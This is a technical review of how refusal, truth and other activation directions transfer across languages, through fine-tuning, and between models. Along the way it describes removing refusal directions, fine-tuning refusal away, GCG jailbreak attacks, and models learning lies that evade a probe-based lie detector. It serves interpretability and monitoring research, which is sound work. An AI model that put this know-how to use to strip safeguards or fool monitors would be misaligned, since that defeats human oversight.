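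The models' replies are better evidence of understanding. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili, so failure to understand the language does not explain why it didn't refuse. In Amharic, however, models often repeated the prompt or produced corrupted script. The tokenizer splits Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the activations before the model can recognise harm.

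The study is observational, so it does not show whether adding the English direction would make these models refuse. The Bashkir result is a reason not to assume that it wouldn't. Oppong and colleagues also report their main figures at a single layer, layer 16, while Wang and colleagues found the strongest alignment around layer 12 in a Llama model of the same size. The low values are good evidence that an English direction from layer 16 would detect harm poorly in most of these cases, but they don't rule out a usable direction at another layer.

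### Shared features and late safety signals

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied every layer of three models in eight languages: English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. For each layer and language, they used sparse autoencoders to find the five features (latents) that best predicted harmful replies, the five that best predicted harmless replies or refusals, and the five that best identified the language of the prompt.

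They used two measures of how much two languages share. The first is the number of features that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with three features in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The second matches each feature's direction in one list with the most similar direction in the other, then averages the cosines. It can detect similar directions even when the lists have no feature in common.

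Features that predicted the safety of the reply were strongest in late layers in all three models. Sharing between languages peaked in the middle layers in Llama and Gemma, but in late layers in Qwen. In Llama and Gemma, the layer with the strongest English signal may therefore be too late for a feature that other languages share, so a user should compare several middle and late layers in the target language.

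English shared the fewest features with other languages in the late layers of every model. This does not contradict the finding that steering with the English refusal direction transfers broadly, because the two studies compared different things. Wang and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only potentially harmful questions and contrasted those that led to harmful replies with those that did not. Their lists of five features also omit much of what a difference of means combines.

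Some safety features had directions similar to those that identify the language, and this overlap affected steering. In one experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese safety features with their Chinese counterparts at layer 19 and checked whether the model still wrote in Vietnamese.

| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | Fall in share of lines in Vietnamese | Fully fluent replies |
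| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.028 | 0.004 | 98% |
| Gemma | 0.223 | 0.051 | 90% |
| Qwen | 0.809 | 0.613 | 64% |

In Qwen, the safety features at this layer were also entangled with the features for each language, so importing the Chinese ones made the model stop writing in Vietnamese much of the time. A steering test that measures only refusals would have missed this side effect. In Llama, strengthening features for harmless replies in German at layer 18, where they overlapped little with language features, reduced harmful replies by 12 percentage points and barely changed the output language. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

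A study of individual neurons and their connections also suggests that models use some of the same safety mechanisms across languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models were safer to begin with in languages whose safety pathways overlapped more with those for English.

### Truth, emotion, values and grammar

Truth directions seem to transfer well between European languages on simple statements. Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction also worked on German translations of its English source statements. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies about capital cities reached an AUROC of 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, but the result held after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. The probe could still have detected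 the instruction to lie instead of the false answer, since the two always occurred together.

Most evidence about emotion comes from methods other than contrastive averages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted function vectors from examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The vectors were highly similar across languages, and they still worked when the researchers added them in a language other than the one they came from. This is more encouraging than Opiełka and colleagues' finding that function vectors also encode the language of their source prompts, but that problem is less likely to arise when a model classifies emotion than when it generates words. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used a learned steering method that typically exceeded 85% accuracy for most emotions. It worked particularly well in French,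 German and Italian, and for many emotions in Hindi.

The results for human values are less uniform. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) compared concept vectors from three 7-billion-parameter models and found that they were least consistent between high-resource and low-resource languages. The vectors agreed most in the intermediate layers. In one pattern, the vectors for other languages resembled each other more than they resembled the English ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar later found a similar pattern for safety features. English is therefore not always the best language to take a direction from, even when it has the most data.

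Persona vectors represent traits of the character a model plays. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), Kim and Kang found that vectors for an "evil" persona transferred better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round. Ivanova's results for English and Bashkir refusal directions have the same asymmetry.

There is much less evidence for toxicity directions. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes cross-lingual testing of such interventions as still at an early stage. Studies that train models to avoid toxic text offer only indirect evidence, because training changes the whole model, while a direction has to work in the model as it is. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that English training helped most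 in languages whose sentence representations were close to those of English. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that transfer was also better with similar scripts and a larger share of the pretraining data. These factors may help predict where a toxicity direction will work.

The comparison covering the most languages tested grammar. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained logistic regression probes to tell whether a verb agreed with its subject in 17 languages, then tested each probe on every other language. Transfer fell as the distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66 over the 272 pairs. In four of the languages, the probes did no better than chance even on the language they were trained on. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47, and distance explained 22% of the variation instead of 44%. Much of the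 apparent effect of distance therefore came from languages in which the probes could not read a signal from the model in the first place.

### Checking a new language

An English direction has to be tested separately for reading and for steering in each new language. The procedure below also distinguishes cases where the direction fails from cases where the model doesn't understand the language.

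1. Measure the model's competence first. For truth, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) defines consistency as the share of claims the model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in the other language. If this share is low, the activations may contain little information about truth for any direction to read. For refusal, measure how often the model refuses harmful requests without steering, and ask it harmless questions on similar topics to check that it understands them.

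2. Build a labelled test set with native speakers. Translate matched positive and negative examples, have native speakers correct them, and add localised versions and hard negatives. Machine translation can be good enough for some purposes, as Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth Knows No Language* when they extended a truthfulness benchmark to Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Models also handled questions about universal knowledge more consistently than those that depended on place or time, so a truth test should report the two kinds separately.

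3. Include enough examples. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which tests English and Hindi probes on mixed Hindi and English text, excludes transfer tests with fewer than five examples in either class. That is a bare minimum. If the true AUROC is 0.8, five examples per class give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.29, while 100 per class give about ±0.06. Users who mix languages within a message need a test set of their own.

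4. Score the examples with the English direction, using the layer and threshold chosen in English. Report AUROC and the false-alarm rate for each language separately. If the ranking is good but the threshold fails, reset the threshold on harmless text in that language.

5. Compare the English direction's AUROC with that of a direction extracted from separate examples in the target language. If both fail, compare other layers before concluding that there is no signal, and choose the layer on examples that will not be in the final test.

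6. Run a split-half test on the target's direction before interpreting its cosine with English.

7. Test steering on both positive and negative examples, with the same range of strengths and random-vector controls as in any other setting. Record the language and fluency of the replies as well as the intended behaviour.

The reading and steering results can lead to different decisions. If the English direction steers well but reads poorly, as it may in Bashkir, a developer could use it to strengthen refusals but should not rely on it as a monitor. For monitoring, the developer could instead translate the text into English and score the translation in a fresh prompt. The score then depends on how much of the meaning the translation keeps, so the developer should try this first on the localised examples, where a translator is most likely to lose the harmful sense.

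## Keeping a direction after the model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning usually leaves the coordinates of the residual stream intact, so a user can apply an old direction to the updated model without fitting a map between the two models. The direction may still work less well for reading or steering than it did before. In experiments, truth directions transferred easily from base models to chat models, but refusal directions from base models mostly failed to steer chat models.

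### Why the coordinates survive

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves the outputs, and therefore the training error, unchanged, so fine-tuning does not push the weights toward a rotation. Models trained separately from different random weights do not share a starting point.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, limits the change further. It keeps each weight matrix *W* fixed and adds a product *BA*, where *B* has only *r* columns, so for any input, the change in the matrix's output is a weighted sum of those columns. With *r* = 16 and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, each matrix can change its output along at most 16 directions. A rotation *R* of the whole space would change *W* by (*R* − *I*)*W*, which generally changes the output along far more than 16 directions.

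Even when a fine-tuned model shares coordinates with the original, its behaviour can change completely, so a direction is not guaranteed to keep the same effect. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with rank-16 LoRA on 243 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Training took about ten minutes and reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 0%.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a base model and its chat version share coordinates by copying activations between them. They ran the base model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the chat model on a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then replaced one of the chat model's activations with the base model's activation from the same layer and token. At the positions that carry the fact, this almost always moved the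 chat model's answer toward "true", so the chat model could use the base model's vectors. Copying from the chat model to the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that chat training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

Fine-tuning can change which direction best separates the examples, the layer where it works best, the scale of its scores, or its effect on behaviour, even when the original and fine-tuned models share the same coordinates.

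### Truth directions in base and chat models

Du and colleagues computed truth directions as differences of means in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They extracted each direction from five datasets of simple statements and tested it on a sixth. They also added or subtracted the direction to try to reverse the model's "true" or "false" answer. A steering score of 0 means the answer did not change, and 1 means the model became completely certain of the opposite answer. The table shows results in the Llama chat model.

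| Statements tested | Reading, chat direction | Reading, base direction | Steering, chat direction | Steering, base direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
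| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On average, the base model's direction did slightly better than the chat model's own, by 0.6 percentage points for reading and 0.02 for steering. The reading figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, which suggests that the threshold carried over too. Results for Mistral were similar. Du and colleagues dropped another fine-tuned Mistral model from the reading test because it did no better than guessing on these datasets, so the reading results cover only models that could do the task.

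The six test sets also contain no systematic negations, conversations or lies told under pressure. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models and found that a truth direction can still work on simple facts after chat training while becoming less useful for sycophantic lies.

### Refusal directions from base models

Du and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to extract a refusal direction from each model. They then added this direction while the model processed 100 harmless prompts and projected it out on 100 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused. "Llama SFT" is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

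| Model | Harmless, unsteered | Own direction added | Base direction added | Harmful, unsteered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 0 | 100 | 8 | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 2 | 75 | 9 | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 99 |

Removing or adding the base model's refusal direction had little effect in the Llama and Gemma chat models. In the Qwen chat model, adding it also worked poorly, but removing it cut refusals from 85% to 13%, most of the effect of removing the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to chat models and count Qwen as further confirmation, but the Qwen results support this only for adding the direction.

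The Llama SFT model is another exception. When Du and colleagues added the base direction to both models, the SFT model refused 85% of harmless prompts and the base model refused 59%. They suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse, and that preference training (learning from comparisons between answers) may have reduced this tendency in the chat model. However, the SFT and chat models are separate fine-tunes of the same base model, so they differ in training data as well as method. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether any change of that size makes the SFT model refuse.

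A direction from the SFT model worked much better in the Llama chat model than the base direction did. Adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts to 98%, and removing it lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%. Both fine-tuned models normally refuse nearly all harmful prompts, while the base model refused only 21%. The base direction may therefore mostly represent the difference between harmful and harmless text and contain little of what makes a chat model refuse. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik, where the model also rarely refused, fit this explanation.

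Length and the choice of layer or token do not explain every failure of a base direction. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so a base direction could fail because it is too short. But projecting out a direction also failed in the Llama and Gemma chat models, and projection does not depend on length. The choice of layer or token does not explain the failure in Gemma, because both the base and chat directions came from layer 23 and the last token.

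Moving a refusal direction from a chat model back to its base model seems to work better. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kissane and colleagues in which directions from chat models also steered their base models.

### Reading can carry over where steering does not

Arditi and colleagues had already found signs of the refusal direction in base models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and their base versions. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In the base models, as in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They conclude that safety training repurposes a direction that already exists in the base model.

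This is compatible with the failed steering. Arditi and colleagues used a chat direction to read a base model, while Du and colleagues used a base direction to steer a chat model. A two-dimensional example shows how reading can succeed while steering fails. Suppose harmless prompts average (0, 0) in both models, while harmful prompts average (2, 6) in the base model and (6, 0) in the chat model. The harmful averages are then also the differences of means, and their cosine is 0.32. Suppose also that the chat model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3.

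| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Read the base model with the chat direction | Averages differ by 2 along the first coordinate |
| Add the chat direction to a harmless prompt in the chat model | (6, 0): refuses |
| Add the base direction to a harmless prompt in the chat model | (2, 6): answers |
| Remove the base direction from a harmful prompt in the chat model | (5.4, −1.8): still refuses |

If activations within each class vary independently along each coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chat direction separates the classes in the base model with an AUROC of 0.998. The base direction separates them in the chat model with an AUROC of 0.996, although it cannot steer that model. Projecting out a direction whose cosine with the model's own direction is *c* leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of the component along the model's own direction, which is 90% here.

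The second coordinate could represent anything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, such as their wording. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the base and chat refusal directions in Llama, although the two directions came from different tokens and prompt templates. Scoring a chat model's activations along the base direction would test the explanation more directly. Neither study did this, so anyone who wants to keep using a base direction as a monitor would need to measure its AUROC in the chat model.

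### When the best layer moves

A refusal direction is more likely to survive fine-tuning when the original model already refuses reliably. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that other developers had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial text. This training can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless. They extracted the refusal direction before and after fine-tuning, using Arditi and colleagues' method to choose the layer and token.

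| Model | Best layer, before → after | Best token, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 14 → 13 | Last → fifth from last |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 14 → 12 | Last → second from last |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 14 → 12 | Last → fifth from last |
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 31 → 21 | Last → last |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 31 → 31 | Last → fifth from last |

Some of these shifts may come from the selection procedure. For the Gemma-2-9B chat model, Du and colleagues chose layer 23 with a similar procedure but different prompts, while Chhabra and colleagues chose layer 31. If several layers work almost equally well, small differences in the data can change which one is chosen. Repeating the selection on different samples of prompts would show how much the chosen layer varies without fine-tuning.

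Chhabra and colleagues then tested the old and new directions at both layers in the medical Llama model. Instead of adding a constant vector, they edited the weights of one layer:

*W*′ = *W* + α**rr**ᵀ*W*

**r** is the refusal direction and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit amplifies the layer's existing output along **r**, so its effect varies with the prompt. The table shows how often two kinds of attack got the model to comply with harmful requests. GCG attacks append a string of characters optimised by a search procedure to prevent refusal. Decoding attacks change how the model samples its output, and here they also omit the chat template.

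| Direction | Edited layer | GCG attacks | Decoding attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | – | 31% | 18.4% |
| Old | New (13) | 4% | 10.8% |
| Old | Old (14) | 20% | 11.6% |
| New | New (13) | 25% | 16.4% |
| New | Old (14) | 27% | 18.6% |

The old direction worked best at the new layer, and re-extracting it made the edit less effective. This comparison covers only one model and two adjacent layers. The gap was large on GCG attacks (4% versus 20%) but under 1 point on decoding attacks, and the GCG gap may partly reflect luck in the search for attack strings.

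To explain the old direction's advantage, Chhabra and colleagues compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts before and after the medical fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the two sets were less separated along the old direction, the new direction, and a freshly computed difference of means tested on held-out prompts. Layer 13's contribution along the old and new directions also fell by about a quarter. Almost none of that drop came from changes to layer 13's weights, so the signal had already weakened in earlier layers.

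The old direction worked better because editing it affected harmful prompts more selectively. Loss of strength does not explain the result, since both directions had weakened. At the last token before the reply, layer 13 wrote much more along the old direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This gap was much smaller for the new direction, which came from the fifth-last token. Anyone re-extracting a direction for steering should therefore include the old layer and token among the candidates and compare how each candidate affects behaviour.

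In their main experiments, Chhabra and colleagues restricted the edit to the part of each layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. They used the old direction at the new layer in all five fine-tuned models. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 66% to 1% in the financial Gemma model, but only from 62% to 47% in the financial Llama model, where the edit also did not reduce the success of decoding attacks. False refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. The old direction therefore remained useful, but the edit's strength had to be tuned for each model. Because these experiments edited weights, they do not show how well adding the same vector to activations would work.

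### Updating a lie detector

Training a model against a detector can change the model's activations and can favour lies that the detector misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied a training process in which both could happen. They trained a logistic regression probe at the middle layer of a chat model to distinguish deceptive answers from truthful ones. A simulated expert rated the answers that the probe flagged as suspicious, and a less reliable simulated judge, which usually preferred undetected lies to the truth, rated the rest. These ratings determined what the model learned to say.

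To evaluate the fine-tuned model, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran its answers through the original model and scored the original model's activations. As a check, they also trained a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations and used it to score that model. The two methods gave the same rate of undetected lies, within error, for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at every detection target they tested.

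This result supports keeping a frozen copy of the original model and running the updated model's answers through it. This avoids retraining the probe, but every answer needs an additional pass through the original model. As when GLM read Gemini's reports, the score may not reflect the state of the model that wrote the answer. The result does not show that the old probe works on the updated model's activations, because each probe was applied only to activations from the model it was trained on.

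The amount of training also limits the conclusion. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities moved during reinforcement learning, close to 0.15, and more aggressive training could change the activations more. The two probes can also have matching rates of undetected lies and still both miss some kinds of lies. On lies that the original models told without being instructed to deceive, the detectors ranked the lie above the truthful answer to the same prompt only 53–72% of the time.

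Even with a frozen reader, fine-tuning can cause false alarms by changing how the model writes. Hollinsworth and colleagues took a detector trained on answers from other sources and applied it to answers that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself. When set to catch nearly all lies, the detector also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. The threshold therefore needs testing on new truthful answers from the updated model as well as on the original test set.

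### Recalibrating or re-extracting

Because the coordinates are shared, a user can run the same texts through both versions of the model and compare their scores along the old direction. If fine-tuning only shifted and stretched the scores, the ranking is unchanged and a new threshold is enough:

*t*_new = *m*_new + (*t*_old − *m*_old) × *s*_new / *s*_old

Here *t* is the threshold, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the shared texts. If the old scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the new ones have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a threshold of 5 becomes 6.

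This calculation needs no labels, but it is valid only if the old and new scores are almost perfectly correlated. The texts should include examples with and without the concept, since a high correlation on unrelated text could come from topic or style. If the correlation is low, the ranking may have changed, and comparing the old direction with a fresh one on held-out labelled examples shows whether re-extraction would help.

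| Result in the updated model | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The old direction ranks as well as a fresh one, but false alarms have changed | Reset the threshold |
| The old direction steers the right way but more weakly | Adjust the strength and check side effects again |
| A fresh direction reads or steers clearly better | Re-extract |
| Old and fresh directions are equally weak | Compare other layers and tokens before replacing the direction |

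If the vector is used for reading, the user should make this comparison at the old layer first. If only the layer has changed, the old vector may still work at the new one. Matching AUROCs are not enough to show that the old vector still works for steering.

If fine-tuning taught the model a behaviour that it rarely showed before, extracting a new direction without testing the old one first is justified, because the old examples probably captured only part of what now controls the behaviour. This applies to refusal directions when a base model becomes a chat model. Extracting a new refusal direction needs only a few hundred prompts, so it takes little compute compared with the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has instead made refusal rare, the updated model may produce too few refusals for a good contrast. The old direction is then worth testing first, as in the medical Llama model.

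## Moving a direction to a different model

Separately trained models do not share coordinates, so a vector from one has no fixed meaning in another until a user fits a cross-model map. This map is a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same text. In the most carefully controlled comparison, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the target model, and transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

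Without a map, a vector from one model does not work in another, even when both have the same number of dimensions. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, took vectors for seven behaviours from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 4,096 dimensions, and added each model's vectors directly to the other. Without steering, the probability of the answer showing the behaviour ranged from 20% to 82%. With the unmapped vectors, it was between 45% and 56% in 13 of 14 cases, about what random guessing would give.

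### Fitting the map

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. **Collect paired activations.** Run both models on the same neutral text, with no labels for the concept. Sadeghi and Becker used 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia, each once in full and once cut in half. Models with the same tokenizer can be paired at every token. Models from different families split text differently, so it is simpler to pair them at the last token, where both have read the whole text.
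2. **Choose the layers.** Many researchers pair layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of 32 with layer 21 of 48. Another option is to compare several target layers and keep the one whose activations correlate best with the source layer's.
3. **Fit a linear map.** Ridge regression finds the matrix *M* and offset **b** that minimise Σ‖**h**_B − *M***h**_A − **b**‖² + α‖*M*‖², where **h**_A and **h**_B are the two models' activations on the same text. The penalty α discourages large entries. It matters because a map from 4,096 to 3,584 dimensions has nearly 15 million entries. An orthogonal Procrustes map is more restricted, since it can rotate or reflect the space but cannot stretch some dimensions more than others.
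4. **Check the fit on new text.** Measure how much of the target's variation the map predicts, both on neutral text and on examples of the concept.
5. **Transfer the direction.** Steering vectors and probes need different rules, derived below.
6. **Run controls.** Send random source directions through the map, and fit a second map after shuffling which source activation goes with which target activation. If the shuffled map works as well as the real one, the correspondence between the models contributed nothing.

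### Two rules for two kinds of vector

A steering vector is a change in the activations. If the source activation moves from **h**_A to **h**_A + **v**, the predicted target activation moves by

(*M*(**h**_A + **v**) + **b**) − (*M***h**_A + **b**) = *M***v**

The offset cancels, so the transferred steering vector is *M***v**.

A probe turns an activation into a score, so the user needs a vector that gives the target's activations the scores that the source probe would have given on the same text. This requires the reverse map, **h**_A ≈ *N***h**_B + **c**. Substituting it into the source probe's score gives

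**w**ᵀ**h**_A ≈ **w**ᵀ(*N***h**_B + **c**) = (*N*ᵀ**w**)ᵀ**h**_B + **w**ᵀ**c**

The transferred probe is therefore *N*ᵀ**w**, the source probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant **w**ᵀ**c** does not affect AUROC, but anyone reusing the source threshold has to include it.

Suppose the forward map doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 0.5). The reverse map halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, so the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). The table shows the probe's scores for two activations under the correct rule and under the forward map, which is wrong for a probe.

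| Source activation | Source score | Target activation | Score along (0.5, 2) | Score along (2, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

The correct rule keeps both scores the same, while the wrong one reverses their ranking. The wrong rule also distorts steering, because adding (0.5, 2) in the target is equivalent to adding (0.25, 4) in the source instead of the intended (1, 1).

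A difference of means used for both reading and steering therefore becomes two different vectors in the target model. The two rules give the same vector only if the map is a pure rotation, whose transpose is also its inverse. Two fitted ridge maps are not exact inverses of each other, and they cannot be if the models have different numbers of dimensions. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used the same two rules but trained both maps together, penalizing them for failing to recover the original activation after mapping it to the other model and back.

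### Maps fitted on the concept's own examples

Huang and colleagues tested eleven concepts in three chat models: Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, they computed the vector as the difference of means from multiple-choice answers. For harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, they used the first principal component of the differences. They fitted each map by ordinary least squares on the same examples they had used to compute the vector. The table gives Llama 2's average probability for the answer that shows the behaviour.

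| Behaviour | Unsteered | Own vector | Vector from Qwen2 | Vector from Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrigibility | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Survival instinct | 33.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Hallucination | 81.4% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Refusal | 74.2% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Across all concepts and measures, Huang and colleagues' results include 108 comparisons between a transferred vector and the unsteered model. The measure moved the intended way in 96, stayed the same in 2 and moved the wrong way in 10. In all 10 of those cases, the target model's own vector had also moved the measure the wrong way. Huang and colleagues themselves report 4 failures out of 216.

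This close agreement may be an artefact of how the maps were fitted. If there are fewer examples than source dimensions, and the source activations are linearly independent, an unpenalised map *T* fits every example exactly, so *T***h**_A(*x*ᵢ) = **h**_B(*x*ᵢ). The source's difference of means is a weighted sum of these activations, Σ*c*ᵢ**h**_A(*x*ᵢ), with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. The map turns it into Σ*c*ᵢ**h**_B(*x*ᵢ), which is the target's difference of means. The same would happen if the source activations were random numbers unrelated to the text. Contrastive stimulus sets usually contain a few hundred to a couple of thousand texts, and these models have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so the seven behaviours probably had fewer examples than source dimensions.

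The control with a random matrix does not address this problem. It left the probabilities between 36% and 60%, but the reported size of the random matrices implies that their entries have a variance of about 1. Such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer, so the control may show only that such a long vector disrupts the model.

A better test is to fit the map on one concept's examples and use it to transfer another concept's vector. Huang and colleagues did this for all eleven concepts, and the measure moved the wrong way in 22 of the 108 comparisons. The harmfulness vector had produced harmful replies to 88–98% of test prompts with its own map. With another concept's map, it did so for 32–64% of prompts in five of the six model pairs and 94% in the sixth. One map can therefore serve several concepts, but less well than the first experiment suggests. Even in this test, the seven behaviours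 share a multiple-choice format, so a map fitted on one of them was fitted on text in the same format as the others.

Huang and colleagues also moved a harmfulness vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to the 7-billion-parameter one. The vector produced harmful replies in at most 54% of cases in the small model and over 85% in the large one. A vector's weak effect in its source model may therefore reflect the limits of what that model can write rather than a fault in the vector. This experiment also used a map fitted on the concept's own examples.

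### From small models to larger ones

Fitting the map on general text avoids this circularity. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of pretraining text, adding chat data for the instruction-tuned versions. They transferred refusal vectors from each model to the other and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies to harmful prompts at a range of steering strengths. The transferred and original vectors had similar effects, although each average came from only 15 replies.

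They also used the multiple-choice behaviours from Tan and colleagues' study. For each question, they recorded how strongly the 9B model preferred the answer showing the behaviour, both with its own vector and with the 2B model's. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated on most tasks. But the unsteered model's preference also varies between questions, and this alone produces a correlation. If neither vector had any effect, the correlation would be 1. Subtracting the unsteered preference from each score would give a fairer test.

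Their formula for transferring a vector also differs from the rule derived above, because it adds the map's offset **b**, giving *M***v** + **b** instead of *M***v**. The offset is the same for every concept. Adding it means that the vectors for a behaviour and its opposite, **v** and −**v**, no longer map to opposite vectors. If the offset is large, all transferred vectors point in similar directions.

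Chen and colleagues used the same pair of Gemma models to test steering into 20 European languages. They subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on its translation, then transferred the resulting vector. To steer, they set the activation's component along the vector to the average value they had measured in the target model on text in the intended language. The table shows the percentage of replies to English prompts that were in the intended language.

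| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

German and Spanish transferred well both ways, while Czech and Latvian did not transfer at all. Transfer was better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. Chen and colleagues also fitted the map on this collection, which contains very little Czech or Latvian. The failures may come from the map rather than from a difference in how the models represent these languages. Refitting the map on text in all 20 languages would distinguish between the two explanations.

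The French row shows that a transferred vector can work better than the target model's own. The 9B model's own vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese worked in only 7–9% of replies, while the transferred ones worked in 53–69%. Chen and colleagues capped their summary ratio at 1, which hides these cases.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well in the chat versions of the two models. Chen and colleagues suspect the chat template is the cause, because its special tokens never appeared in the text used to fit the map. A map meant for chat models should therefore be fitted on data that includes chat-formatted text.

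Probes trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model also transferred to the 160-million-parameter one, where their average accuracy across eight classification datasets was about the same as that of probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder features did badly on code and language identification until Chen and colleagues retrained them on the target model.

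### A map from the vocabulary alone

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models without running either on any text. A transformer has an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of this vector with the final activation sets how likely the token is to come next. Lee and colleagues took the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens from two models with the same tokenizer and used least squares to fit a linear map from one set to the other. They then applied the map to steering vectors from middle layers.

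Vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models usually shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's choices on seven behaviours much as its own vectors did. In the GPT-2 family, transferred toxicity vectors usually reduced toxic output about as much as the originals. Lee and colleagues explain this transfer by how the residual stream works. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the final activation makes that token more likely, and a vector added earlier partly persists to the end because each layer only adds to what is already there. Steering vectors also tend to lie near the unembeddings of related tokens. For example, the reverse of a vector for preferring immediate rewards was close to the unembeddings of "wait" and "delay".

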